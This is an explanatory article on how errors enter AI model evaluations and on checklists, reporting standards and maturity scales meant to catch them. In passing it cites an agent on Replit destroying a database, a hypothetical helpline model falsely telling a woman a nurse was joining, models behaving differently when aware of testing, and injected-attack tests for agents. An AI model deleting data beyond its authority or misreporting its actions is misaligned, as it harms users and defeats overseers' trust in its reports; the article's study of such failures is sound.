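# Standards, checklists and maturity levels for evaluating AI models

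## What a model evaluation is and how it goes wrong

Standards, checklists and maturity levels for AI evaluation are written procedures for keeping errors out of the tests used to judge AI models. Most of these tests now cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An evaluation is a set of tasks given to a model under a fixed procedure, with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark is a published evaluation that many people run to compare models. In some evaluations, the model gives one answer to each question. Others test an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, until it finishes a task.

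OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that evaluation results inform its decisions about deployment and safety, so a flawed evaluation can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model can reason mathematically. GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a common way to support such a claim and is simple enough to follow from end to end. An error can enter at any step between the claim and the decision that rests on it: the construct, the test items, the prompt and settings, the model's answers, the grader or the aggregate score.

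The usual error in the claim itself is to make it too broad, which leaves the score unchanged but leads readers to think it means more than it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities, crediting a model that does well on maths problems with mathematical reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K as a worked example. They judged it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but were more guarded about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

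The construct is the ability or tendency that the evaluator wants to measure, which for GSM8K is multi-step mathematical reasoning. GSM8K problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model that plans a solution correctly but multiplies wrongly loses the point. The benchmark's creators noticed this problem and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would have built this remedy into the benchmark, because otherwise one laboratory may test with a calculator and another without.

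A test item is one question or task. Some GSM8K items have a wrong answer in the key, and others have no single right answer. One item of the second kind gives the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. Using ten gives 192 cows and using twenty gives 176, so at most one of these answers can match the key. Faulty items lower the scores of good models.

Estimates of how many benchmark questions are faulty vary between researchers. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They estimated that 5% of GSM8K questions were faulty, though their tally for a sample of 300 (26 questions discarded, one answer corrected) comes to 9%. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of how models reason, found about 2% in a sample of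 1,000 (nine ambiguous questions and eleven wrong answers). The 9% and 2% counts differ almost entirely because the researchers threw out different numbers of questions for bad wording, which is a matter of judgement. Both methods also miss a faulty question when the models agree with the answer key.

Next the evaluator has to choose a prompt and settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, examines these choices in *Why benchmarking is hard*, using GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four public programs for running the benchmark used different prompts. Their default temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Some companies that host models for others caused more trouble by cutting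 answers off early or returning error messages, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in its experiment.

Such faults belong to elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows what it can do. The score comes out too low if elicitation is weak, and too high if the evaluator tunes the prompt on the same items used for the final score. *Best Practice*, the official guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ranks this second mistake among the most common and consequential. Evaluators can avoid it with a held-out set, which is a group of items they keep unseen during tuning and use only for the final score.

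A model may answer a question correctly from memory instead of by reasoning. GSM8K is public, so a model can encounter its problems during training and later recite the answers. This is called contamination, and it raises the score. Bean and colleagues point out that scores drop significantly on newly written problems of the same kind, and conclude that contamination has likely contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years.

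A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether each answer counts as correct. For GSM8K, a program compares the model's final answer with the key and accepts only an exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail and lower the score. Graders of computer code run hidden tests, which can be just as strict. The Decoder's article *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete work pass.

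The aggregate score, *p*, is usually the share of items that the grader marked correct. The *n* items are a sample of the many that someone could have written, so *p* has a standard error of roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 83%, so chance can move the score several points either way. Epoch AI's 74% and 80% both fall inside that interval, which is consistent with its judgement that the differences were not statistically significant. A score reported alone doesn't show this uncertainty, and only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

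In a separate comparison, Epoch AI set developers' own GPQA scores beside its independent runs and found that most agreed closely. This is evidence that developers run simple tests properly and that published scores are not mostly made up. It doesn't show whether the questions were sound or the claim too broad, since both parties used the same questions.

An evaluation can also go wrong at the last step, when someone uses the results to make a decision. Faulty items lower a model's score, but they can still lead people to trust the model too much, because people can blame any failure on the items. By early 2025 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and the common view was that faulty items caused the remaining failures. Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty items from GSM8K and fourteen other old benchmarks. On most of the fifteen, more than half of the models' failures had been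 the benchmark's fault. But on most of them, no model got everything right even after the faulty items were removed. A buyer who needs near-perfect arithmetic would want to know which failures were real.

### What makes an evaluation valid

Long before language models, engineers distinguished verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended use. NASA's software handbook contrasts building the product right with building the right product. A bookshelf that matches its drawing to the millimetre passes verification, but it fails validation if the design is too shallow to hold books.

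Official usage is looser than the slogan. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) defines validation in two ways, one of which, determining whether a system satisfies specified requirements, is hard to distinguish from verification. The international definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry on *validation* is more useful here because it ties the word to "a specific intended use". Verifying an evaluation means checking that the code sends the prompts and applies the answer key as the written procedure requires. Validating it means checking that the score supports the claim someone will base on it. For example, a flawless run of the maths benchmark GSM8K would still be poor evidence of legal judgement.

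Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures its construct and not something else. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. A written driving test has good construct validity for measuring whether someone knows the rules of the road, but little for measuring whether they can park.

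For agents, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the problem into two conditions. Task validity holds when a task can be solved if, and only if, the agent has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent did the task. Together they form a chain of equivalences:

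ability ⇔ task done ⇔ grader reports success

Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction. The table illustrates task validity with a locksmith's exam and outcome validity with a parcel-tracking app.

| Condition | How it breaks | Everyday case | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task validity | Task done without the ability | The candidate finds a key under the mat | Up |
| Task validity | Ability present, task impossible | The lock has rusted solid | Down |
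| Outcome validity | Success reported, task not done | The app shows "delivered" but the courier went to the wrong house | Up |
| Outcome validity | Task done, failure reported | The parcel is on the table and the app shows "lost" | Down |

No real evaluation meets these conditions perfectly. On a four-option multiple-choice test, blind guessing gets a quarter of the items right. Some evaluations fall much further short. Zhu and colleagues describe a customer-service benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. The claim can also fail when both conditions hold. If every GSM8K item were sound and every mark correct, the score would measure grade-school maths very well, but a claim about "logical reasoning" would still require a further inference.

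### The 2021 taxonomy of benchmarking failures

Researchers had catalogued many of these failures before chatbots became common. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that analysed evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems, and found the same faults recurring across them. It sorted the faults into those that affect the measurement itself (internal validity) and those that affect the inference from it to other problems (external validity).

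Threats to internal validity include differences in implementation, errors in building the test set, overfitting through repeated use of one test set, and comparison with weak baselines. Unreported choices about how to process the text could shift BLEU, the standard automatic score for machine translation, by as much as 1.8 points, at a time when 0.14 points separated first place from second on one leaderboard. In CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training data, and removing them lowered models' performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

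Problems of external validity arose when scores didn't carry over beyond the test. Some models that appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, which treat the condition and were visible in most of the positive training images. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a..." was right 87% of the time.

Part of the taxonomy is out of date. Liao and colleagues reported, with some surprise, that a decade of reusing popular test sets had produced little or no overfitting. They were mostly describing systems that researchers trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. A modern language model trains on text from much of the public internet, which may include the test. The taxonomy also doesn't cover weak elicitation or evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which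 may change its behaviour. Its main division, between internal and external validity, has held up better. According to the Network's guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show both, along with reproducibility.

These faults persisted after they were identified. The review by Bean and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2024, found that only 53.4% of benchmark papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. That figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

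### Preventing, detecting and disclosing an error

A procedure can prevent an error, detect it or disclose it. Prevention keeps the error out of the score that people use. Detection finds it after the score is published. Disclosure tells readers that the score may contain the error, but the score can still be wrong even when the disclosure is complete and honest.

The history of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix real software bugs, includes all of these. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500. This prevention surely kept out many bad problems, but not enough. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. The audit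 covered only suspicious problems, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems it found are enough to make up 16% of the 500. This detection came eighteen months after release, when the scores had long been standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

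Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Readers can work out from this that the 23 missing problems leave a range of possible full scores 4.6 percentage points wide, but the disclosure doesn't narrow that range.

These effects are easy to confuse, but they change different measurements. If a procedure prevents errors, evaluations that follow it should contain fewer errors than comparable evaluations that do not. If it detects errors, the number of known errors rises. If it only improves disclosure, the share of reports that mention a problem can reach 100% without any score becoming more accurate.

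### Four instruments and what each controls

A checklist guides the person doing a piece of work by listing items to do, confirm or answer at a set point. For example, one item on Bean and colleagues' checklist is to keep a held-out set of tasks. Reading this while designing a benchmark may prevent an error because there is still time to act on it, whereas the night before publication it is only possible to record whether it was done.

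A reporting standard lists what a published evaluation must disclose, such as the number of items or the exact prompt. It may also prevent errors indirectly, if an evaluator who knows that the sample size will be public takes care to choose a decent one. Reporting standards and checklists can overlap. For example, Bean and colleagues advise authors to publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item they skipped.

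A formal standard is a document of requirements that a recognised standards body has adopted. An outsider must be able to assess whether a product or an organisation meets them, which rules out much sensible advice. For example, nobody can test whether software "shall process data quickly", so NASA's handbook rewrites this as a requirement to process one gigabyte of satellite data within ten seconds under normal conditions. Guidance does not set requirements. The verification handbook of ECSS (2010), the European body for space standards, states that it contains none and that the standard prevails if the two conflict.

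A maturity level is a position on a scale of how systematic a practice or product is. A team that improvises a new procedure for every model would be near the bottom, and a team that follows a written procedure and revises it after each mistake would be higher. The level describes the team's habits, so it doesn't establish whether any particular score is correct.

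## Maturity levels of evaluation practice

There is no single official scale for grading how well a team evaluates AI models. Published scales cover related subjects, such as software teams, security products, AI agents and how companies handle AI risk, and their requirements overlap a good deal. The four levels described here are an illustration based on those requirements. No standards body has adopted them, and the boundaries between them could reasonably be drawn elsewhere.

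### One evaluation on four rungs

*An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* (Abrol, Chia and colleagues) uses the example of a helpline for pregnant women that runs on a language model. One woman writes that her mother-in-law is angry with her. Another writes that she has had a headache and vomiting since yesterday morning and can't see properly. The second woman's symptoms are danger signs, and the helpline should connect her to a nurse at once. The developer might want to claim that it does this reliably.

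At the lowest level, the developer types in a few messages, reads the replies and is satisfied. This catches obvious failures quickly. But the developer hasn't decided beforehand what counts as a failure, so a reply that vaguely recommends seeing a doctor may pass one day and fail the next. According to *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026), evaluations of every kind, from automated benchmarks to attacks by human testers, often lack a definition of what they are testing. It gives the example of a claim that a system makes the fewest errors in clinical patient care, based on tests that mostly covered electronic medical records.

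At the second level, the developer has a fixed set of messages and a written protocol. Experts or typical users write the messages and an ideal reply to each, as Abrol and colleagues recommend. The protocol fixes the prompt, the settings and the scoring rule. For example, a reply to an emergency might pass only if it connects the woman to a nurse. The developer can now compare two versions of the helpline fairly, but the score will be too high if the developer also tunes the prompt on these messages.

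The third level adds held-out messages, a statement of uncertainty and a review of the records. *AgentStripes*, a maturity model for AI agents (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), can supply some of the detail. For evidence from test runs, it requires at least five repetitions of every scenario, and the agent must meet the pass criterion every time. A helpline that handles each emergency correctly 98% of the time would pass all five runs of an emergency only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If it passed 90 of 100 held-out emergencies under this rule, the 95% interval for its pass rate would run from roughly 84% to 96%.

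Reviewing the records means reading what the helpline did as well as what it wrote. A reviewer might find that it told a woman a nurse was joining the chat when the connection had timed out. A grader that saw only the reply would have passed it. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a "container fallacy", the assumption that if records exist, they must be enough to answer an auditor's question. When an AI agent on the coding platform Replit destroyed a database in July 2025, the destruction was well documented, but no single record showed what authority the agent had for it. Similarly, a log of the helpline's replies can't show whether the call to the nurse went through.

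At the highest level, an independent party reproduces the result. For example, a hospital receives the protocol, runs the evaluation itself and gets 81%. The difference from the developer's result might come from a setting that the developer never wrote down. If the hospital also writes its own messages, it tests whether the original ones were typical. If it only reruns the original set, a mistake in the ideal replies can go unnoticed through all four levels, unless someone checks those replies along the way.

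Abrol and colleagues also define four levels, but theirs grade what a team evaluates rather than how well it does so. The levels move from whether the model behaves properly to whether people use the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves their health or income. A study of health outcomes can therefore rank higher than a test of the model's replies even if it is done less carefully.

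### The Capability Maturity Model and the Common Criteria

Most maturity scales derive from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute in the United States developed for software organisations in the late 1980s. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, credit it with the template that nearly everyone has copied since, in which a handful of levels, typically five, run from ad hoc work to continuous improvement. Its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), specifies the practices that an organisation must have at each level, so a firm that reviews its code very well but doesn't plan its projects stays near the bottom. The rationale is that practices build on one another; measuring a procedure statistically, for example, is of little use if half the staff don't follow it.

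Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, licensed laboratories examine a product and assign it one of seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. As Naik and colleagues explain, a higher level means a more rigorous examination, whatever security functions the product claims to have. The levels therefore do not rank products by how secure they are. A firewall with modest claims that a laboratory checked exhaustively can hold a higher level than a firewall with more ambitious claims that were checked less thoroughly.

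That separation suits model evaluation because a score can be high but uncertain. The AI Assurance Levels proposed for outside audits also grade confidence in a conclusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction by describing process and outcome separately in a matrix with four grades (lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading).

### Taking the minimum or the average

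A maturity model combines many judgements into one level, and the method of combining them can change the result. The ML Test Score, a rubric from 2017, rates how ready a machine-learning system is for real use. It has 28 tests in four sections: data, the model, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for a test it runs by hand and a full point for one it has automated. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

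A team that scores 5 for data, 4.5 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring has an ML Test Score of 1, because the rubric uses the lowest of the four scores. Their mean would be 4.1. In the rubric's key, a score of 1 indicates possibly serious holes in reliability, while a score above 3 and up to 5 indicates testing strong enough for mission-critical systems.

The minimum is the better rule here because the sections guard against different failures. Superb infrastructure tests won't reveal that a model's predictions have been getting worse since launch, which is what monitoring is for. The minimum also gives a team a reason to work on its weakest section next. Automating one more infrastructure test could lift the mean from 4.1 to 4.4, but only work on monitoring can raise the minimum above 1. The drawback is that improving the other three sections doesn't raise the score,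 which may discourage the people who do that work.

In evaluations, too, a narrow confidence interval can't compensate for a wrong answer key, so averaging the ratings for "statistics" and "answer key" would be misleading.

Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, chose averages. Their model rates organisations against the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of recommended practices from NIST. It consists of 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". An evaluator judges each one low, medium or high on three metrics:

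- coverage, meaning how much of the recommended activity the company does;
- robustness, meaning how regular, systematic and well resourced the work is;
- input diversity, meaning how many kinds of people inside and outside the company contribute.

Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 gives a score of 1, 4 or 5 gives 2, 6 or 7 gives 3, 8 gives 4, and 9 gives 5. Strengths already offset weaknesses at this stage, since a company that is high on coverage and robustness but low on input diversity gets 7 points and a score of 3, the same score as a company that is medium on all three.

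The evaluator then averages the statements within each of the framework's four pillars (map, measure, manage and govern). An average can hide a low score. If the "measure" pillar had only four statements, a company that scored 5 for measuring security, privacy and accuracy and 1 for measuring fairness would average 4. Dotan and colleagues also offer averages by subject, which would reveal the low fairness score. Comparing the pillars is also informative, because a company with a high score for governing and low scores elsewhere may have written policies that it doesn't carry out.

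The larger difficulty is that the average depends on subjective judgements. Dotan and colleagues expect "vast variations" between evaluators and regard some subjectivity as a strength, since they aim to help a company explain and improve its practice. That aim is reasonable for an internal discussion, but the variation makes the scores a poor basis for comparing companies. The model also deliberately does not measure whether a company's efforts work, and its designers warn that a company could look mature while its systems still do harm.

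### The MLCommons ladder

*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The ladder rates an agent for one task at a time, such as booking flights. The agent must pass one level before anyone tests it for the next, so its rating is neither an average nor a simple minimum.

| Level | What the agent must show |
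|---|---|
| R0, research grade | There is some evidence that it may be able to do the task |
| R1, capable | It can do the task in ordinary circumstances |
| R2, bounded | It stays within its supported tasks |
| R3, confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private information, acts at the user's direction and copes with unusual situations |
| R4, secure | It resists attack and misuse |
| R5, reliable | It behaves consistently and helpfully |

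The main reason to test the levels in order is to save money. Good tests are expensive, there are thousands of tasks, and the security of a stock-ordering agent doesn't matter to a shop if the agent can't order stock. In a fictional example from MLCommons, an agent called InventoryAI, which its makers had tuned on a research benchmark for running a small shop, scores 95% on that benchmark but only 54% on the stricter test for R1. The table lists it as "not eligible" for every later level, which saves five or six rounds of testing.

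A buyer should read "not eligible" as "untested". If a company deploys an agent that is bad at ordering stock, the agent could still leak customer data, and the ladder does not measure that risk.

When the prototype appeared in December 2025, no agent had definitively qualified for R1 testing on any task. For flight booking, shop orders and phone support, McGregor and colleagues looked at whether agents could succeed four times in a row. An agent with a 90% success rate would do so only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). They expected agents to qualify soon, but said they knew of no benchmark rigorous enough for any level above R0.

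One part of their reasoning seems too confident. They accept a low score on a research benchmark as reliable evidence that agents can't do the task, though they allow that a high score may be an accident or a trick. But faulty items also lower scores, as OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed. Somebody should check that the tasks are solvable before a low score keeps an agent off the ladder.

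### AgentStripes: grading the evidence

AgentStripes rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes, combining a weighted average with minimum requirements. Unusually, its developers measured how stable the levels are. The levels grade the agent's engineering, such as whether it stops when stuck in a loop, so they don't directly grade evaluations. However, its way of grading evidence would be easy to apply to evaluations.

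Assessors rate 40 capabilities in 12 areas from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They separately record the evidence for each rating, using the grades in the table. The last column applies to the "safety behaviours", such as stopping runaway loops and getting approval before actions with real consequences. The weakest evidence for any of these behaviours sets the limit.

| Grade | Evidence | Credit | Most stripes possible |
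|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | 4 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own environment | 1.00 | 6 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

A capability with rating *r* and evidence credit *e* contributes *c* = (*r*/3) × *e*. The overall score is 100 times the average of these contributions, weighted 3, 2 and 1 for high, medium and low severity. Every 12.5 points earns a stripe.

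When rating is multiplied by credit, a strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation scores slightly higher than an adequate one that an assessor can see in the code. The first scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, and the second scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47.

An agent's score earns it a level, measured in stripes, but three gates can cap that level. An agent stays at 0 stripes if it lacks any of the basics, such as instructions that let someone else run it. It can't exceed 1 if any of the main safety capabilities rates below 2, and it can't exceed 2 until test runs have demonstrated the safety behaviours. In a worked example from Naik and colleagues, an invented agent scores 51.25, enough for four stripes, but gets only two because no test run has demonstrated its safety behaviours.

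To show in those runs that an agent can tell data from instructions, for instance, a developer must test it against at least twenty attacks hidden in outside content. The attacks must come from a published collection and be withheld from the developer until the test. None may trigger a consequential action in any of the five repetitions.

#### Results on 30 repositories

Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public code repositories containing agents. They didn't run the agents for these ratings, so two stripes was the highest possible result. Three language-model judges read a selection of files from each repository, rated the capabilities and quoted the lines that supported each rating. A program then checked that the quoted lines existed, but not whether they supported the ratings.

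Eighteen repositories received a definite level: 17 got one stripe and one got two. The level of the other 12 was undetermined because the judges had not seen the files they needed. The typical agent folder held over 130 text files, and the typical judge saw 11. Whenever the judges left a gate undecided, the missing material was in the repository. These 12 results reflect the assessment procedure and shouldn't count against the agents.

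The most useful experiment was to judge the repositories again. When a new panel of judges read the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of files changed as well, only 11 of 22 did, and about 45% would have matched by chance because nearly every result is 0 or 1. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.79 with the same files and 0.09 with different ones.

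Where both panels rated a capability, they mostly agreed, even when the files differed. The gates turned small gaps in the evidence into different levels, since a single missing file can leave a basic requirement unverified and lower the whole agent's level. Minimum rules stop strength in one area from hiding weakness in another, but they also let one accident of sampling decide the result. An assessor who uses them needs to ensure that the evidence for each gate is complete, or else report a range, as Naik and colleagues do.

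The thresholds mattered far more than the weights. Randomly changing the credits and weights 2,000 times never altered more than one of the 30 final levels at a time. Relaxing the safety gate to accept a rating of 1 altered 13 of them. The authors set that threshold using their own judgement, without outside experts.

All five authors work for Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, and they designed the model and ran the assessment themselves. They declare no competing interests. They revised the rules after seeing results on these same repositories, used judges from one family of models, and had no human raters. Nobody has checked whether agents with more stripes fail less often, and the paper acknowledges that any claim that they do "would be unsupported" until a proper study exists.

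### Do higher levels mean fewer errors?

Every maturity model is based on the assumption that moving up its levels reduces errors. Conventional software is the best place to test this, because researchers have decades of CMM assessments and defect records for it.

*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one large firm. It found that products developed at higher CMM levels had higher quality. Following the more mature process took extra effort, but the better quality saved more effort and time than the process added, presumably because there was less to fix.

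*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm and found that higher levels of process improvement significantly reduced the likelihood that a defect was severe. The paper addresses the worry that formal procedures catch only easy mistakes, and it calls the earlier evidence on this "equivocal". Its result is encouraging, but a dataset of defects is better suited to showing how severe they were than how many a different process would have prevented.

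By contrast, *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) measured delivered defects relative to software size in 61 projects and found a small difference that was not statistically significant. With only 61 projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it doesn't refute the earlier results, but it does make a large and universal benefit less plausible.

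The favourable studies also have weaknesses. Each draws on a single firm, as does a related conference paper by Harter and Slaughter that covers twelve years of products from one company's systems integration division. None assigned maturity levels at random. A firm that moves up the levels over a decade probably also buys better tools and hires more experienced people, and statistical analysis can only partly separate these causes. Overall, the evidence modestly supports the view that disciplined processes reduce software defects.

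It is much less certain that this carries over to AI evaluation. People tend to notice software defects because a program crashes or a customer complains, and a mature team can learn from that. A flawed evaluation usually produces a plausible number, as SWE-bench Verified did for eighteen months. A team could therefore follow its written procedure for years without any sign that the procedure was wrong.

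The AI scales have no comparable outcome studies. Besides AgentStripes, the MLCommons scale is a prototype, and Dotan and colleagues left empirical testing to future work. Researchers could test a scale for evaluation practice directly by having auditors search evaluations from teams at different levels for faulty items and grading errors, then comparing the counts. The auditors should not know the teams' levels, and they must search each evaluation equally hard, because a mature team that reviews its own records will know of more errors than a careless team does.

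Such a study would first need levels that different assessors can assign consistently. Naik and colleagues found no other maturity model for agents that reports how consistently assessors assign its levels. Outside AI, *Maturity²* (Wolf, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) compared four maturity models that NIST cites for "crypto agility", an organisation's ability to replace its encryption methods. Three had no level criteria that different people could verify and agree on, and the fourth had them only in part.

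Organisations rarely fit a single maturity level, because different parts of them work at different levels, and they seldom advance in the expected order. Bosch and colleagues trace this objection to critics of the CMM in the 1990s. Dotan and colleagues heard a version of it from a start-up that had AI ethics processes but had not written them up as company policy, and so feared a lower score on a scale that puts policy first. Bosch and colleagues had themselves published a five-level model, but gave up the single scale after interviewing eighteen senior practitioners. Their replacement rates eight dimensions separately, and they insist that higher isn't always better, since the right position depends on how much authority an organisation gives its AI.

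The pregnancy helpline shows how the objection applies to evaluation. Its developer might test emergency referrals with held-out messages and an outside hospital, but judge empathy by reading only a few replies. Rating the developer "level 4" would make the claim about empathy seem better supported than it is, while "level 1" would understate the work on referrals. Assigning a level to each claim avoids both mistakes.

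## How a checklist for AI work is designed

Most checklist designers start by collecting mistakes that people have already made. They turn each into an item, decide who answers it and when, and state what evidence counts. They then try the list out, check whether two people using it give the same answers, and revise it.

Aviation has used checklists the longest. In 1935 a Boeing bomber crashed during a US Army trial because its expert pilots hadn't released a lock that stops the tail controls from moving while the plane is on the ground. Higgins and Boorman report in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists* that Boeing re-entered the competition with the same aircraft and a set of pilot checklists, and won.

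### REFORMS and data leakage

REFORMS is a checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning as evidence. One of the failures that prompted it was a paper claiming that a model could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, which *Scientific American* and Axios both covered. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that the figure came from data leakage, which roughly means testing a model on its training data or very similar data. Researchers also found leakage in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had already been cited more than 600 times. Leakage had affected hundreds of papers in dozens of fields.

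Leakage can be hard to spot. Suppose a researcher rescales every patient's blood pressure using the average for the whole dataset before splitting the patients into a training group and a test group. The average includes the test patients, so the training data carries a little information about them. The researcher should have split the patients first and taken the average from the training group alone.

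In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) set out to write one checklist for many unrelated fields because the same errors kept appearing in them. They wanted to reduce errors in carrying out and interpreting studies, and to make the remaining errors easier for outsiders to find. They started from the usual steps of a machine-learning project and drew on three existing checklists: one from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, one for prediction models in health research and one for AI in medical imaging.

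Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research discussed a draft checklist online and edited it together. They removed items that would apply to only a few studies, to save users time and effort, and then each separately flagged unclear items. The discussion also convinced them that the items needed explaining, so they wrote guidelines on what a sufficient answer to each one contains. The final checklist has 32 items in eight modules.

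| Module | Items | Example of what authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Study goals | 3 | The population that the claim is about |
| Computational reproducibility | 5 | The exact version of the code |
| Data quality | 7 | Why the data represent that population |
| Data preprocessing | 3 | Which samples they excluded, and why |
| Modelling | 6 | How they chose the final model and its settings |
| Data leakage | 3 | How they dealt with duplicates between training and test data |
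| Metrics and uncertainty | 3 | Confidence intervals, and how they calculated them |
| Generalisability and limitations | 2 | Where they don't expect the findings to hold |

Kapoor and colleagues' *REFORMS checklist template* requires authors to give the section or page where the information for each item appears, or to justify leaving the item blank. An author who reads the leakage module before splitting the data can prevent a leak, but a referee who receives the completed form can only detect one. A journal that requires the form at least gets disclosure.

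The consensus process shows that nineteen experts found the items sensible, but not that studies using REFORMS contain fewer cases of data leakage. Most of the nineteen had spoken at or organised a workshop on the reproducibility crisis, so they needed little persuading that a checklist was necessary.

REFORMS would also need adapting for evaluations of language models. Some of its items concern how researchers trained their own model, and an evaluator of a commercial chatbot would have to replace these with items about prompts and tools. One leakage item requires authors to justify that no information from the test data reached training. Outside evaluators often couldn't do this, because they usually can't see what a commercial model was trained on.

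### Who answers, and when

There are two common ways to use a checklist. Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto*, as SuperSummary quotes it, calls them "read-do" and "do-confirm". With a read-do list, people read each step and then do it, as with a recipe. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and experience, then stop and confirm that they have done everything.

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, compared do-confirm and read-do checklists in aviation. They watched 42 crews at one airline over 72 flights, interviewed pilots from seven airlines and studied accident reports. Most airlines preferred a form of do-confirm. The crew sets up the aircraft, then one pilot reads out each item, both look at the control, and the other pilot states its position. A set-up error remains only if both pilots miss it during this check. A read-do list has no separate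 set-up, so an interrupted crew can skip a step without noticing.

For an AI evaluation, a read-do checklist seems better suited to installing an unfamiliar benchmark, because nobody knows the steps by heart. A do-confirm checklist seems better for the final check before a scored run, ideally with a second person reading the list. Do-confirm takes more effort because someone has to recheck work that is supposedly finished.

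Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. After 14 interviews, they ran two rounds of workshops in which participants marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes. Participants felt strongly that the list had to fit the way their teams already worked, so the researchers arranged it by stage of development and looked for "pause points", moments when a team already stops before going on.

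An evaluation also has natural pause points, such as just before prompt tuning, the first scored run and publication. A checklist item about keeping a held-out set belongs at the first of these.

Madaio and colleagues also found a social reason to schedule checklist items at set times. Work on fairness mostly depended on individuals who cared about it, and some feared that speaking up would hurt their careers. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to object. A scheduled item makes raising the problem part of somebody's job. But it can't supply resources that a team lacks. Participants agreed that they should consult the people their systems affect, though most thought this would be difficult.

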